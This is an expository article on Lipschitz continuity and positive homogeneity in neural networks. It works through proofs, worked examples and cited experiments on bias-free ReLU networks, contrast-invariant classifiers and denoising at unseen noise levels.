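# Lipschitz continuity and positive homogeneity in neural networks

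## Definitions of Lipschitz continuity and positive homogeneity, and how they are related

A function is Lipschitz continuous if the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed constant times the distance between their inputs. It is positively homogeneous if multiplying its input by any positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. Homogeneity is an exact equation, but it only relates inputs on the same ray from the origin, whereas the Lipschitz inequality covers every pair of inputs.

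A neural network is a function of its inputs and of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use Lipschitz constants to limit how much a small disturbance of an image can change a classifier's scores. They use homogeneity to work out the effect of rescaling the image or the weights.

### A small network to work with

A feed-forward network passes a vector $x$ through $D$ successive layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant vector $b$ (the bias), and then applies a non-linear function, the activation, to each coordinate. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a network as this kind of composition. The activation here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer commonly omits the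 activation so that outputs can be negative.

Here is an example with two layers, two inputs and one output, $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)$, where

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1,3)$ the matrix gives $(4,-2)$, the bias turns that into $(3,-2)$, the ReLU gives $(3,0)$, and the output is $3$.

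The Euclidean norm $\lVert x\rVert$ measures the length of a vector $x$. It is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, so $(3,4)$ has norm 5. The spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector, and it equals the largest singular value of $W$. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 triples $(1,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged and stretches every other nonzero vector by a factor from 1 to 3, so its spectral norm is 3. The spectral norm can be larger than the absolute value of every eigenvalue. Both eigenvalues of $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ equal 1, but its spectral norm is about 1.62.

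The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a function $f$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. It gives the best linear approximation to $f$ near $x$, so $f(x+h)\approx f(x)+J(x)h$ for a small step $h$. For example, the function $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1x_2,\;x_1)$ has Jacobian $\begin{pmatrix}x_2&x_1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. For a ReLU network, the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices, with zeros replacing the row for each ReLU that has a negative input. Near $(1,3)$, only the first ReLU in the example network is active, so $f(x)=x_1+x_2-1$ and $J=(1\;\;1)$.

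### Lipschitz continuity

A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert\le K\,\lVert u-v\rVert\qquad\text{for every pair of inputs }u,v.$$

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $K$ for which $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz. The sine function and the ReLU are both 1-Lipschitz. The square root is not $K$-Lipschitz on $[0,1]$ for any $K$, because its slope grows without limit near zero. For a single layer before its activation, $x\mapsto Wx+b$, the bias cancels in the difference $f(u)-f(v)=W(u-v)$, so the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert$.

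Any number above the Lipschitz constant also satisfies the inequality, so it is easy to mistake such a bound for the constant itself. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had done this for two common activations, giving 1 as the constant of both the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. The true constants are $\tfrac14$ for the sigmoid and $\tfrac12$ for the softmax. Results proved with the value 1 still hold, but their guarantees are weaker than necessary, by a factor of four for the sigmoid and two for the softmax, and this looseness can compound across the layers of a deep network.

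The definition above is global, since it covers all pairs of inputs. Many functions are Lipschitz on every bounded region but not globally. For example, $x^2$ has no finite global constant, but it is $2R$-Lipschitz on the interval $[-R,R]$. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the local Lipschitz constant as the smallest $K$ that works for all pairs of inputs inside a given region. Even when a global constant exists, a local one can be much smaller, because the global constant must also hold for distant pairs. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) observes that the global constant can therefore be loose and fail to capture how the network behaves near a particular input.

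Checking every pair of points is hopeless in practice. Fortunately, on a convex domain (one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points) the Lipschitz constant is simply the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian:

$$K=\sup_x\lVert J(x)\rVert .$$

The supremum is there because the largest value may be a limit that no single point attains. To see why the formula holds for a smooth function, walk from $v$ to $u$ in a straight line and add up the changes along the way:

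$$f(u)-f(v)=\int_0^1 J\big(v+t(u-v)\big)\,(u-v)\,dt .$$

If every Jacobian on the segment has norm at most $K$, the integral has norm at most $K\lVert u-v\rVert$. Conversely, suppose $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz and take a step of length $\varepsilon$ from $x$ in a unit direction $w$. The output moves by at most $K\varepsilon$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives $\lVert J(x)w\rVert\le K$ for every unit vector $w$, so $\lVert J(x)\rVert\le K$.

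That argument requires the domain to be convex. Let the domain be two separate intervals, $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$, and let $f$ equal 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The derivative is zero everywhere, but the Lipschitz constant is 1, because points just below 1 and just above 2 are about one unit apart and their outputs differ by 1. Jordan and Dimakis state their version of the formula for any open set, but this example shows that the set must also be convex. Boxes and balls are convex, so the formula holds in the usual applications. For example, *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) uses interval arithmetic to enclose every Jacobian that a network can have on a box, which gives a guaranteed bound on the constant.

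ReLU networks also have kinks, where no Jacobian exists. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. At a kink one can use Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which consists of all the limits of Jacobians at nearby differentiable points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Jordan and Dimakis extend the formula to non-smooth functions with several outputs by taking the supremum over these generalised Jacobians. Averaging matrices cannot produce a norm larger than the largest norm among them, so, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out, the non-differentiable points can be ignored.

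Software can still compute the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example $2x-\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch takes the derivative of the ReLU at zero to be 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at $x=0$. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors do not occur in ReLU networks in "general position", a condition that almost all choices of weights and biases meet. Networks without biases are an exception, because all their ReLUs switch at the origin, and the condition does not allow more ReLUs than there are inputs to switch at the same point. Evaluating the Jacobian away from the kinks avoids the problem.

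A Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used to measure inputs and outputs, which may differ, so it means little without them. For example, consider the function that sums the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image. Its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{784}=28$ if the input distance is Euclidean. If the distance is the largest change in any one pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the constant is 784, because every pixel can change by that amount at once. If it is the total of the absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ norm), the constant is 1. The choice of norm can also affect how hard the constant is to compute. For ReLU networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) describes the $\ell_1$ constant as computable in polynomial time, whereas the known method for the $\ell_\infty$ constant is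 efficient only when the input has few dimensions. From here on, norms are Euclidean unless the text says otherwise.

### Positive homogeneity

A function $f$ is positively $k$-homogeneous if

$$f(ax)=a^k f(x)\qquad\text{for every input }x\text{ and every }a>0 .$$

The exponent $k$ is called the degree and can be any real number. The norm $\lVert x\rVert$ and $\max(x_1,x_2)$ have degree 1, and the product $x_1x_2$ has degree 2. The function $x/\lVert x\rVert$, which keeps a vector's direction and discards its length, has degree 0. Functions of degree 0 are also called scale-invariant. Many functions, such as $x+1$ and $\sin x$, are not positively homogeneous of any degree.

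The word "positively" is there because the equation need not hold for negative multipliers. Doubling $t$ doubles $\sigma(t)$, but negating $t$ need not negate $\sigma(t)$. If the definition also required the equation to hold for $a=-1$, it would exclude the ReLU and every norm.

The letter $k$ has two meanings in this subject. In "$k$-Lipschitz", which textbooks often write, it is a bound on slope, while in "$k$-homogeneous" it is an exponent. The function $x\mapsto5x$ is 5-Lipschitz and 1-homogeneous. The function $x\mapsto x^2$ is 2-homogeneous and is not $K$-Lipschitz on the whole line for any $K$. Below, $K$ always means a Lipschitz constant and $k$ a degree. The letter $L$ also has several meanings in the literature. Jordan and Dimakis use it for the Lipschitz constant, Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, use it for the degree, and Luo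 and colleagues use it for the number of layers.

The degree of homogeneity can depend on which argument is scaled. The network $w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$ has degree 1 in its input $x$ but degree 2 in its weights $(w_1,w_2)$ taken together, since doubling both weights quadruples the output.

### Combining functions

Networks are compositions, so what matters most is how the two properties behave when one function feeds into another. Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K_f$ and $g$ has $K_g$. Applying the definition twice gives

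$$\lVert g(f(u))-g(f(v))\rVert\le K_g\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert\le K_gK_f\lVert u-v\rVert .$$

The product of two functions' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the constant of their composition. Let $f$ triple the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and leave the second unchanged, and let $g$ triple the second and leave the first unchanged. Each has constant 3, so the bound is 9, but the composition triples both coordinates and has constant 3. The bound is loose here because the direction $f$ stretches most is not the one $g$ stretches most. A more extreme case is $\sigma(-\sigma(t))$, which is zero for every $t$ and so has constant 0, although the bound is 1.

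Degrees behave better. If $f$ has degree $k$ and $g$ has degree $m$, then

$$g(f(ax))=g\big(a^kf(x)\big)=a^{km}g(f(x)),$$

so the composition has degree exactly $km$, with no slack. Designers of networks can use this to set a degree in advance. *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (2026) starts from building blocks of degree $n$ and raises them to a power $k$ that the user chooses, which gives a function of degree $nk$.

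The sum of two functions' Lipschitz constants is again only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of their sum. A sum of homogeneous functions has a degree only if their degrees are equal, so $x+x^2$ has none. A bias is a constant function, with Lipschitz constant 0 and degree 0. Adding a nonzero bias to a 1-homogeneous layer therefore leaves its Lipschitz constant unchanged, but the layer is no longer homogeneous. This is why the proof that ReLU networks are 1-homogeneous covers only networks without biases.

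### Euler's identity, and how sensitivity changes with scale

Lipschitz continuity and positive homogeneity are related through the Jacobian. Its norm determines the Lipschitz constant, and homogeneity determines how the Jacobian changes under scaling.

Start from $f(ax)=a^kf(x)$ and differentiate both sides with respect to $a$. The chain rule gives $J(ax)\,x=ka^{k-1}f(x)$. Setting $a=1$ yields Euler's identity:

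$$J(x)\,x=k\,f(x).$$

Now differentiate the same equation with respect to $x$ instead. This gives $a\,J(ax)=a^kJ(x)$, and dividing by $a$,

$$J(ax)=a^{k-1}J(x).$$

The Jacobian of a $k$-homogeneous function is homogeneous of degree $k-1$. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is homogeneous of degree 2. Its Jacobian, $(x_2\;\;x_1)$, has degree 1, and multiplying it by $x$ gives $2x_1x_2$, twice the function.

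Conversely, any function that satisfies Euler's identity at every point is $k$-homogeneous. For fixed $x$, let $g(a)=f(ax)$ with $a>0$. The identity gives $a\,g'(a)=k\,g(a)$, whose only solutions are multiples of $a^k$, so $f(ax)=a^k f(x)$. Euler's identity also implies that the gradient of a homogeneous function of non-zero degree determines the function with no unknown constant of integration, because $f(x)$ is the inner product of the gradient and $x$, divided by $k$. *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* uses this to recover a function from a module that only outputs its gradient.

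These derivations assume that the function is differentiable, which ReLU networks are not at their kinks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved both rules for non-smooth functions that satisfy a chain rule and are locally Lipschitz, meaning Lipschitz in some neighbourhood of each point. Ji and Telgarsky showed that Euler's identity holds for every generalised gradient at a kink even without the chain rule, and *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2024) states the scaling rule assuming only that the function is locally Lipschitz. *Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network* (2023) proves that a locally Lipschitz function that is zero at the origin is homogeneous if and only if it satisfies Euler's identity almost everywhere.

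At the input $(1,3)$, the small network from earlier satisfies Euler's identity only when its bias is removed. Without the bias, the output is $4$ and the Jacobian is $(1\;\;1)$, so the Jacobian times the input is $1+3=4$, as the identity requires with $k=1$. With the bias, the Jacobian and the product are the same, but the output is $3$. The difference of $-1$ is the bias of the active ReLU. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the difference $k f(x)-J(x)x$ to measure approximate homogeneity, on the grounds that the blocks of modern networks are often not exactly homogeneous. It allows the degree $k$ to differ between regions.

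The scaling rule for the Jacobian has an immediate consequence for sensitivity. Taking norms gives $\lVert J(ax)\rVert=a^{k-1}\lVert J(x)\rVert$. Along any ray from the origin, the sensitivity of a degree-0 function falls in proportion to $1/\lVert x\rVert$. For degree 1 it stays constant, and for degree 2 it grows in proportion to $\lVert x\rVert$. With three simple functions of a vector in two or more dimensions, the numbers look like this:

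| Function | Degree | Jacobian norm at $\lVert x\rVert=0.1$ | at $\lVert x\rVert=1$ | at $\lVert x\rVert=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/\lVert x\rVert$ | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $\lVert x\rVert$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lVert x\rVert^2$ | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

The top row is fairly intuitive, because a step of fixed size changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one.

### Only degree 1 allows a finite global Lipschitz constant

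The table suggests that Lipschitz continuity fails near the origin for degree 0 and far from the origin for degree 2. A short general proof confirms this without using derivatives.

Suppose $f$ is $k$-homogeneous, not constant, and $K$-Lipschitz for some finite $K$. Because $f$ is not constant, there are inputs $u$ and $v$ with $f(u)\ne f(v)$. Multiply both by $a>0$. Their outputs are now $a^k\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert$ apart, and the inputs are $a\lVert u-v\rVert$ apart, so the Lipschitz inequality becomes

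$$a^{k-1}\le K\,\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert}{\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert}\qquad\text{for every }a>0 .$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number. If $k>1$, the left-hand side exceeds it once $a$ is large enough. If $k<1$, the same happens once $a$ is close enough to zero. Only $k=1$ is left. (Constant functions have to be set aside because they are 0-homogeneous and also 0-Lipschitz.)

So a function of degree 0 or 2 can only have a local constant, on a region that stays a fixed distance from the origin for degree 0 or is bounded for degree 2. The map $x/\lVert x\rVert$ is $1/r$-Lipschitz on the set of inputs with norm at least $r$, and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $2R$-Lipschitz on the ball of radius $R$. For degree 1, the local constant on any ball around the origin, however small, equals the global one. This is because scaling a pair of inputs changes the input distance and output distance by the same factor,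 so every pair in the whole space has a scaled-down copy inside the ball with the same ratio of output distance to input distance.

Degree 1 is necessary, then, but it is not sufficient. Write points of the plane in polar coordinates, with distance $r$ from the origin and angle $\theta$, and consider

$$f(r,\theta)=r\sqrt{\lvert\sin\theta\rvert}.$$

Multiplying a point by $a$ multiplies $r$ by $a$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so $f$ is 1-homogeneous. It is also continuous, but it is not Lipschitz. When $\theta$ is small, the points at angles $0$ and $\theta$ on the unit circle are about $\theta$ apart, and their outputs differ by about $\sqrt\theta$. The ratio of output difference to distance is about 10 at $\theta=0.01$ and about 100 at $\theta=0.0001$, and it grows without bound as $\theta$ approaches 0. The sensitivity of $f$ is constant along each ray but has no upper bound across rays.

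What $f$ lacks is good behaviour on the unit circle, and that turns out to be the only thing that can go wrong. A 1-homogeneous function is globally Lipschitz exactly when it is Lipschitz on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of norm 1. One direction is trivial, since a global constant also works on the sphere. For the other, let $S$ be the Lipschitz constant on the sphere and $M$ the largest value of $\lVert f\rVert$ there. Write $\hat x=x/\lVert x\rVert$, and likewise $\hat y$. Homogeneity gives $f(x)=\lVert x\rVert f(\hat x)$, so

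$$f(x)-f(y)=\lVert x\rVert\big(f(\hat x)-f(\hat y)\big)+\big(\lVert x\rVert-\lVert y\rVert\big)f(\hat y).$$

The last term has norm at most $M\lVert x-y\rVert$, because two lengths cannot differ by more than the distance between the vectors. The term before it has norm at most $S\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\hat x-\hat y\rVert$. To control that, rescale $y$ to the length of $x$. The rescaled vector is $\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\hat x-\hat y\rVert$ away from $x$, and one can get from $x$ to it by going first to $y$ and then along the ray of $y$. Neither leg is longer than $\lVert x-y\rVert$. Altogether,

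$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le(2S+M)\,\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

This argument comes from Mandal's *A Proper Closed Subspace of the Lipschitz Dual Containing the Linear Dual* (2025), which adds the origin to the sphere. $M$ is then at most the Lipschitz constant on the enlarged set, and the global Lipschitz constant is at most 3 times the constant on that set. The proof works for any norm. *Tensor preduals, positive homogeneity and harmonicity in two-Lipschitz spaces* (2026) uses the same estimate for functions of two vectors that are homogeneous in each vector, with a factor of at most 9.

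With Euclidean norms and a single output, the bound on the Lipschitz constant can be improved. Colesanti, Knoerr and Pagnini (2024), in *The homogeneous decomposition of dually translation invariant valuations on Lipschitz functions*, split the gradient of a 1-homogeneous function at a point $x$ of the unit sphere into a part along the sphere and a part pointing outwards. The outward part is $f(x)x$, by Euler's identity. They conclude that the length of the gradient is at most $M+S$. Since the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem sharpens this to $\sqrt{M^2+S^2}$. The gradient does not change along rays, so the same bound holds for the global Lipschitz constant. In the counterexample, the length of the outward part never exceeds 1, but the slope along the circle is unbounded.

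Every 1-homogeneous function on the real line is Lipschitz, because the "unit sphere" there is the two points $1$ and $-1$, and any function on two points is Lipschitz. The graph of such a function is two straight half-lines that meet at the origin, and Mandal shows that its Lipschitz constant is the absolute value of the steeper slope. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses the same description to check the activations in the JAX software library. Only the identity, the ReLU and the leaky ReLU (which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero) have degree 1.

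Gorokhovik and Trafimovich (2017) remark in *Saddle representations of positively homogeneous functions by linear functions* that in higher dimensions a 1-homogeneous function can be as complicated as an arbitrary function on the sphere. They arrange the 1-homogeneous functions in nested classes, from linear to piecewise linear, Lipschitz and finally continuous. The counterexample belongs only to the outermost class. A ReLU network without biases is piecewise linear, because it is linear on each of finitely many cones that cover the input space. Its Jacobian therefore takes only finitely many values, so its Lipschitz constant is finite and equals the largest norm among them. The small network above, without its bias, has four cones, on which the gradient is $(0\;\;2)$, $(1\;\;1)$, $(-1\;\;1)$ and $(0\;\;0)$, so its global Lipschitz constant is 2.

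## Why a ReLU network without biases is 1-homogeneous

Multiplying a number $z$ by a positive factor $a$ does not change its sign. The ReLU therefore either keeps both $z$ and $az$ or sets both to zero, and in each case $\sigma(az)=a\,\sigma(z)$. Matrix multiplication satisfies $W(ax)=a\,Wx$. For one layer without a bias, the two facts together give

$$\sigma(W(ax))=\sigma(a\,Wx)=a\,\sigma(Wx).$$

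The next layer then receives its usual input multiplied by $a$, so the same step applies again. Repeating it through all $D$ layers gives

$$f(ax)=W_D\,\sigma\big(W_{D-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1\,ax)\big)=a\,W_D\,\sigma\big(W_{D-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\big)=a\,f(x).$$

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, give this proof for networks that remove noise from images. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, argue one neuron at a time instead. (The degree is 1 in the input. Scaling all the weights of the same network gives degree $D$.)

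The running example from here on is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sigma(2x_1)-\sigma(x_1-x_2).$$

At $(3,1)$ the network outputs $6-2=4$. Doubling the input to $(6,2)$ doubles the output to $12-4=8$. At $(-3,-1)$ both ReLUs output $0$, so the network outputs $0$ rather than $-4$, and the rule fails for negative multipliers.

### What a bias changes

Adding a bias of 1 inside the first ReLU gives the network $f_b(x)=\sigma(2x_1+1)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$. The outputs at $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$ become $7-2=5$ and $13-4=9$, but homogeneity of degree 1 would require the second output to be 10. No other degree works, because the output at $a\,(3,1)$ for $a>0$ is $4a+1$, which is not a constant multiple of any power of $a$.

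Scaling the biases along with the input restores homogeneity. For one layer, $\sigma(W(ax)+ab)=a\,\sigma(Wx+b)$, and the factor passes through the remaining layers as before. In the example, doubling both the input and the bias, which becomes 2, gives $14-4=10$. Hanin and Rolnick state the general rule that multiplying the input and every bias by $a$ multiplies the output by $a$.

The same rule shows what happens to a network with fixed biases when its input is very large. Write $f_b$ for the network with biases $b$ and $f_0$ for the same network with its biases deleted. Then

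$$\frac{f_b(ax)}{a}=f_{b/a}(x)\;\longrightarrow\;f_0(x)\qquad\text{as }a\to\infty,$$

because the output depends continuously on the biases and $b/a$ shrinks to zero. In the example the ratio at $(3,1)$ is $4+1/a$, which is 5 at $a=1$, 4.1 at $a=10$ and 4.01 at $a=100$.

The gap always shrinks at least as fast as $1/a$. Each bias shifts its own layer's output by at most $\lVert b\rVert$, and the later layers multiply that shift's size by at most the product of their spectral norms. Adding up these shifts gives a constant $C$ that bounds $\lVert f_b(x)-f_0(x)\rVert$ for every input $x$. Dividing by $a$ leaves a gap of at most $C/a$. In the example, $C$ is 1.

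Near the origin, the biases dominate. At $0.01\,(3,1)$, the bias-free network outputs 0.04 and the biased one outputs 1.04.

### Cones, and an exact linear formula

Scaling an input by a positive number leaves every ReLU of a bias-free network in the same state, on or off. An activation region, the set of inputs that share one pattern of states, is therefore a cone, meaning that if it contains $x$, it contains the ray from the origin through $x$. The running example has four cones, separated by the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_1=x_2$. With the bias, the boundary $x_1=0$ moves to $x_1=-\tfrac12$ and the lines no longer meet at the origin.

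Forcing every boundary through the origin can reduce the number of regions considerably. With two inputs, a first layer of ten ReLUs can create at most 56 regions with biases and 20 without, because ten lines can cut the plane into 56 pieces, but only 20 if they all pass through one point. Hanin and Rolnick prove that deleting all the biases from a deep network never increases its total number of activation regions.

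Inside a cone the network is linear, and Euler's identity with $k=1$ gives $f(x)=J(x)\,x$. In the example, the Jacobian at $(3,1)$ is $(1\;\;1)$, so $J(x)\,x=4$. A network with biases satisfies $f(x)=J(x)\,x+c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is constant within each region. Mohan and colleagues call $c(x)$ the net bias. It equals 1 at $(3,1)$ in the biased example.

The exact formula can be used to divide an output among the inputs that produced it. Integrated Gradients, a standard method for this, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to $x$, then multiplies each component of the average by the change in that coordinate. Computing the average usually takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. In a bias-free network with a baseline of zero, the gradient is the same along the whole line, so one evaluation is enough. In the example, $x_1$ receives $3\times1=3$ and $x_2$ receives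 $1\times1=1$, which add up to the output of 4.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and extend it to any degree $k\ge1$, where the gradient scales as $a^{k-1}$ along the line and averaging it gives a factor of $1/k$. The reduction in computation matters most when the attributions are part of the training objective, because they must then be computed at every step. Hesse and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Integrated Gradients made training thirty times slower. Removing the biases from their own networks reduced accuracy only slightly.

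### Degrees of other components

Many other components also have an exact degree of homogeneity. The table below gives each component's degree in its input, with biases omitted. It includes attention, in which a transformer replaces the vector of each token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted sum over the tokens. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of token vectors, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

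| Component | Formula | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | $t$ for $t>0$, $\alpha t$ otherwise | 1 |
| Max pooling | largest value in a group | 1 |
| Convolution, average pooling | linear maps | 1 |
| Residual sum | $x+F(x)$ | 1 if $F$ has degree 1, none if $F$ has another degree |
| Squared ReLU | $\sigma(t)^2$ | 2 |
| ReLU-gated unit | $\sigma(Wx)\odot Vx$ | 2 |
| Linear attention, unnormalised | $(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top(XW_V)$ | 3 |
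| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | none |
| SwiGLU | $s(Wx)\odot Vx$, with $s(t)=t/(1+e^{-t})$ | none |
| Softmax | $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ | none |

Linear attention has degree 3 because the tokens enter three times, twice in the weights (as queries and keys) and once in the vectors being summed. Some versions apply a ReLU to the queries and keys and divide the attention output by the sum of the weights. That sum has degree 2, so the division leaves degree 1.

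Because degrees multiply under composition, three squared-ReLU layers in a row have degree 8.

GELU has no degree of homogeneity because the factor $\Phi(t)$ depends on the size of $t$ as well as its sign. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.32, while doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 2.05. A homogeneous function would give the same factor both times. For SwiGLU with a single input and both weights equal to 1, the same doublings multiply the output by 4.82 and 4.46, so it has no degree either. Softmax could only have degree 0, because its outputs always sum to 1. Degree 0 is ruled out because doubling the scores $(1,0)$ changes the first output from 0.73 to 0.88.

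These failures are mild for GELU. It is close to $t/2$ when $t$ is near zero, and $\mathrm{GELU}(at)/a$ tends to $\sigma(t)$ as $a$ grows. GELU is therefore nearly 1-homogeneous when $|t|$ is very small or very large, and less so in between.

### Classifiers that ignore contrast

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If the network has no biases, multiplying all the pixel values by $a>0$ multiplies every score by $a$. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the prediction doesn't change. This assumes that black is zero at the network's input. Many image pipelines first subtract an average pixel value, which acts as a bias and breaks the property for the original image.

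Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in whether they had biases. They darkened the test images by multiplying them by factors as small as 0.0001. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean, which would have broken 1-homogeneity, so they omitted it from the CIFAR-100 network and relied mainly on Fixup, a special choice of initial weights, for the ImageNet network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

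| Dataset and network | Biases | ×1 | ×0.25 | ×0.1 | ×0.025 | ×0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | yes | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 42.84 | 10.28 |
| | no | 88.27 | 88.27 | 88.27 | 88.27 | 88.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | yes | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 | 10.12 | 10.00 |
| | no | 89.02 | 89.02 | 89.02 | 89.02 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | yes | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
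| | no | 67.33 | 67.33 | 67.33 | 67.33 | 67.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | yes | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 3.39 | 0.10 |
| | no | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 |

The proof guarantees the constant rows. The first column is the informative one because it shows how much accuracy the networks lose at normal contrast when the biases are deleted. The loss is negligible on the three smaller datasets and about 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet. The MNIST comparison is weak evidence because 88% is a poor score on that dataset. Geng and colleagues also trained the biased networks on darkened images. These networks roughly matched the bias-free ones for factors from 0.25 to 0.01, but still did badly at 0.001 and below.

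They attribute the small drop in performance to what they call directionality. Copies of an image at different contrasts lie on one ray and should all get the same label, so a network loses no accuracy by being unable to tell them apart. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), two-layer networks without learned biases also classify standard image datasets about as well as two-layer networks with them.

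Geng and colleagues also claim a robustness guarantee. If two images have the same activation pattern and the same predicted class, every image on the straight line between them has that class too. This is true with or without biases, because any ReLU network is affine (linear plus a constant) within an activation region, and the regions are convex. The class that scores highest at both images therefore scores highest all along the line. However, the guarantee rarely applies. Suitable pairs were easy to find in networks of 30 neurons with about 30% accuracy, but there were none in networks with accuracy above 90%.

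Contrast does affect a bias-free classifier's confidence, because scaling the scores moves the softmax probabilities towards or away from certainty. If the scores for two classes are 4 and 3, the first class gets probability 0.73. Doubling the image's pixel values raises this to 0.88, multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.99995, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.52. An all-black image gives every class the same probability. Geng and colleagues call this equality fairness and suggest that it might help with gender or racial bias, but equal probabilities for a black image imply nothing about the probabilities for photographs of people.

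ReLU networks with biases are also overconfident at large scales. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every input $x$, the softmax confidence of a ReLU network at $ax$ tends to 1 as $a$ grows. A ray from the origin crosses only finitely many linear regions, so it eventually stays in one, where each score is a straight-line function of $a$. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others then grows without bound. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical linear parts in that region, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate confidence, only delays the effect. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

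### Denoising at noise levels absent from training

The clearest practical benefit of deleting biases so far is in image denoising, which means recovering a clean image $x$ from $y=x+n$, where $n$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$. In blind denoising, the network does not receive $s$ as an input. Noise levels below are measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

Mohan and colleagues compared four convolutional architectures, each with and without biases: DnCNN (a 20-layer network), a recurrent network, a U-Net and a simplified DenseNet. They trained the networks on 400 photographs from the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset and tested them on 68 others. Training covered only a limited range of noise, for example levels from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 55. Both versions of each architecture worked well within that range, but beyond it the networks with biases performed much worse, while the bias-free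 ones continued to denoise well. For example, a bias-free DnCNN trained on noise up to level 10 still cleaned an image at level 90, while the version with biases did poorly.

The decomposition $f(y)=J(y)\,y+c(y)$ helps to locate the failure. In the biased networks, the net bias $c(y)$ was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly above them, where performance collapsed.

Homogeneity also suggests why the bias-free networks do better. Scaling a noisy image by $a$ scales both the clean image and the noise, and the error scales with them:

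$$f(ay)-ax=a\,\big(f(y)-x\big).$$

Cleaning an ordinary image at noise level 90 is therefore the same problem as cleaning a copy with one-ninth of the contrast at level 10. The bias-free network was trained at that lower noise level, though perhaps not on images so faint. Homogeneity makes success at level 90 plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the training data must also include enough low-contrast detail. Mohan and colleagues conclude that biases prevent generalisation to new noise levels and that removing them allows it, but not that the absence of biases fully explains it.

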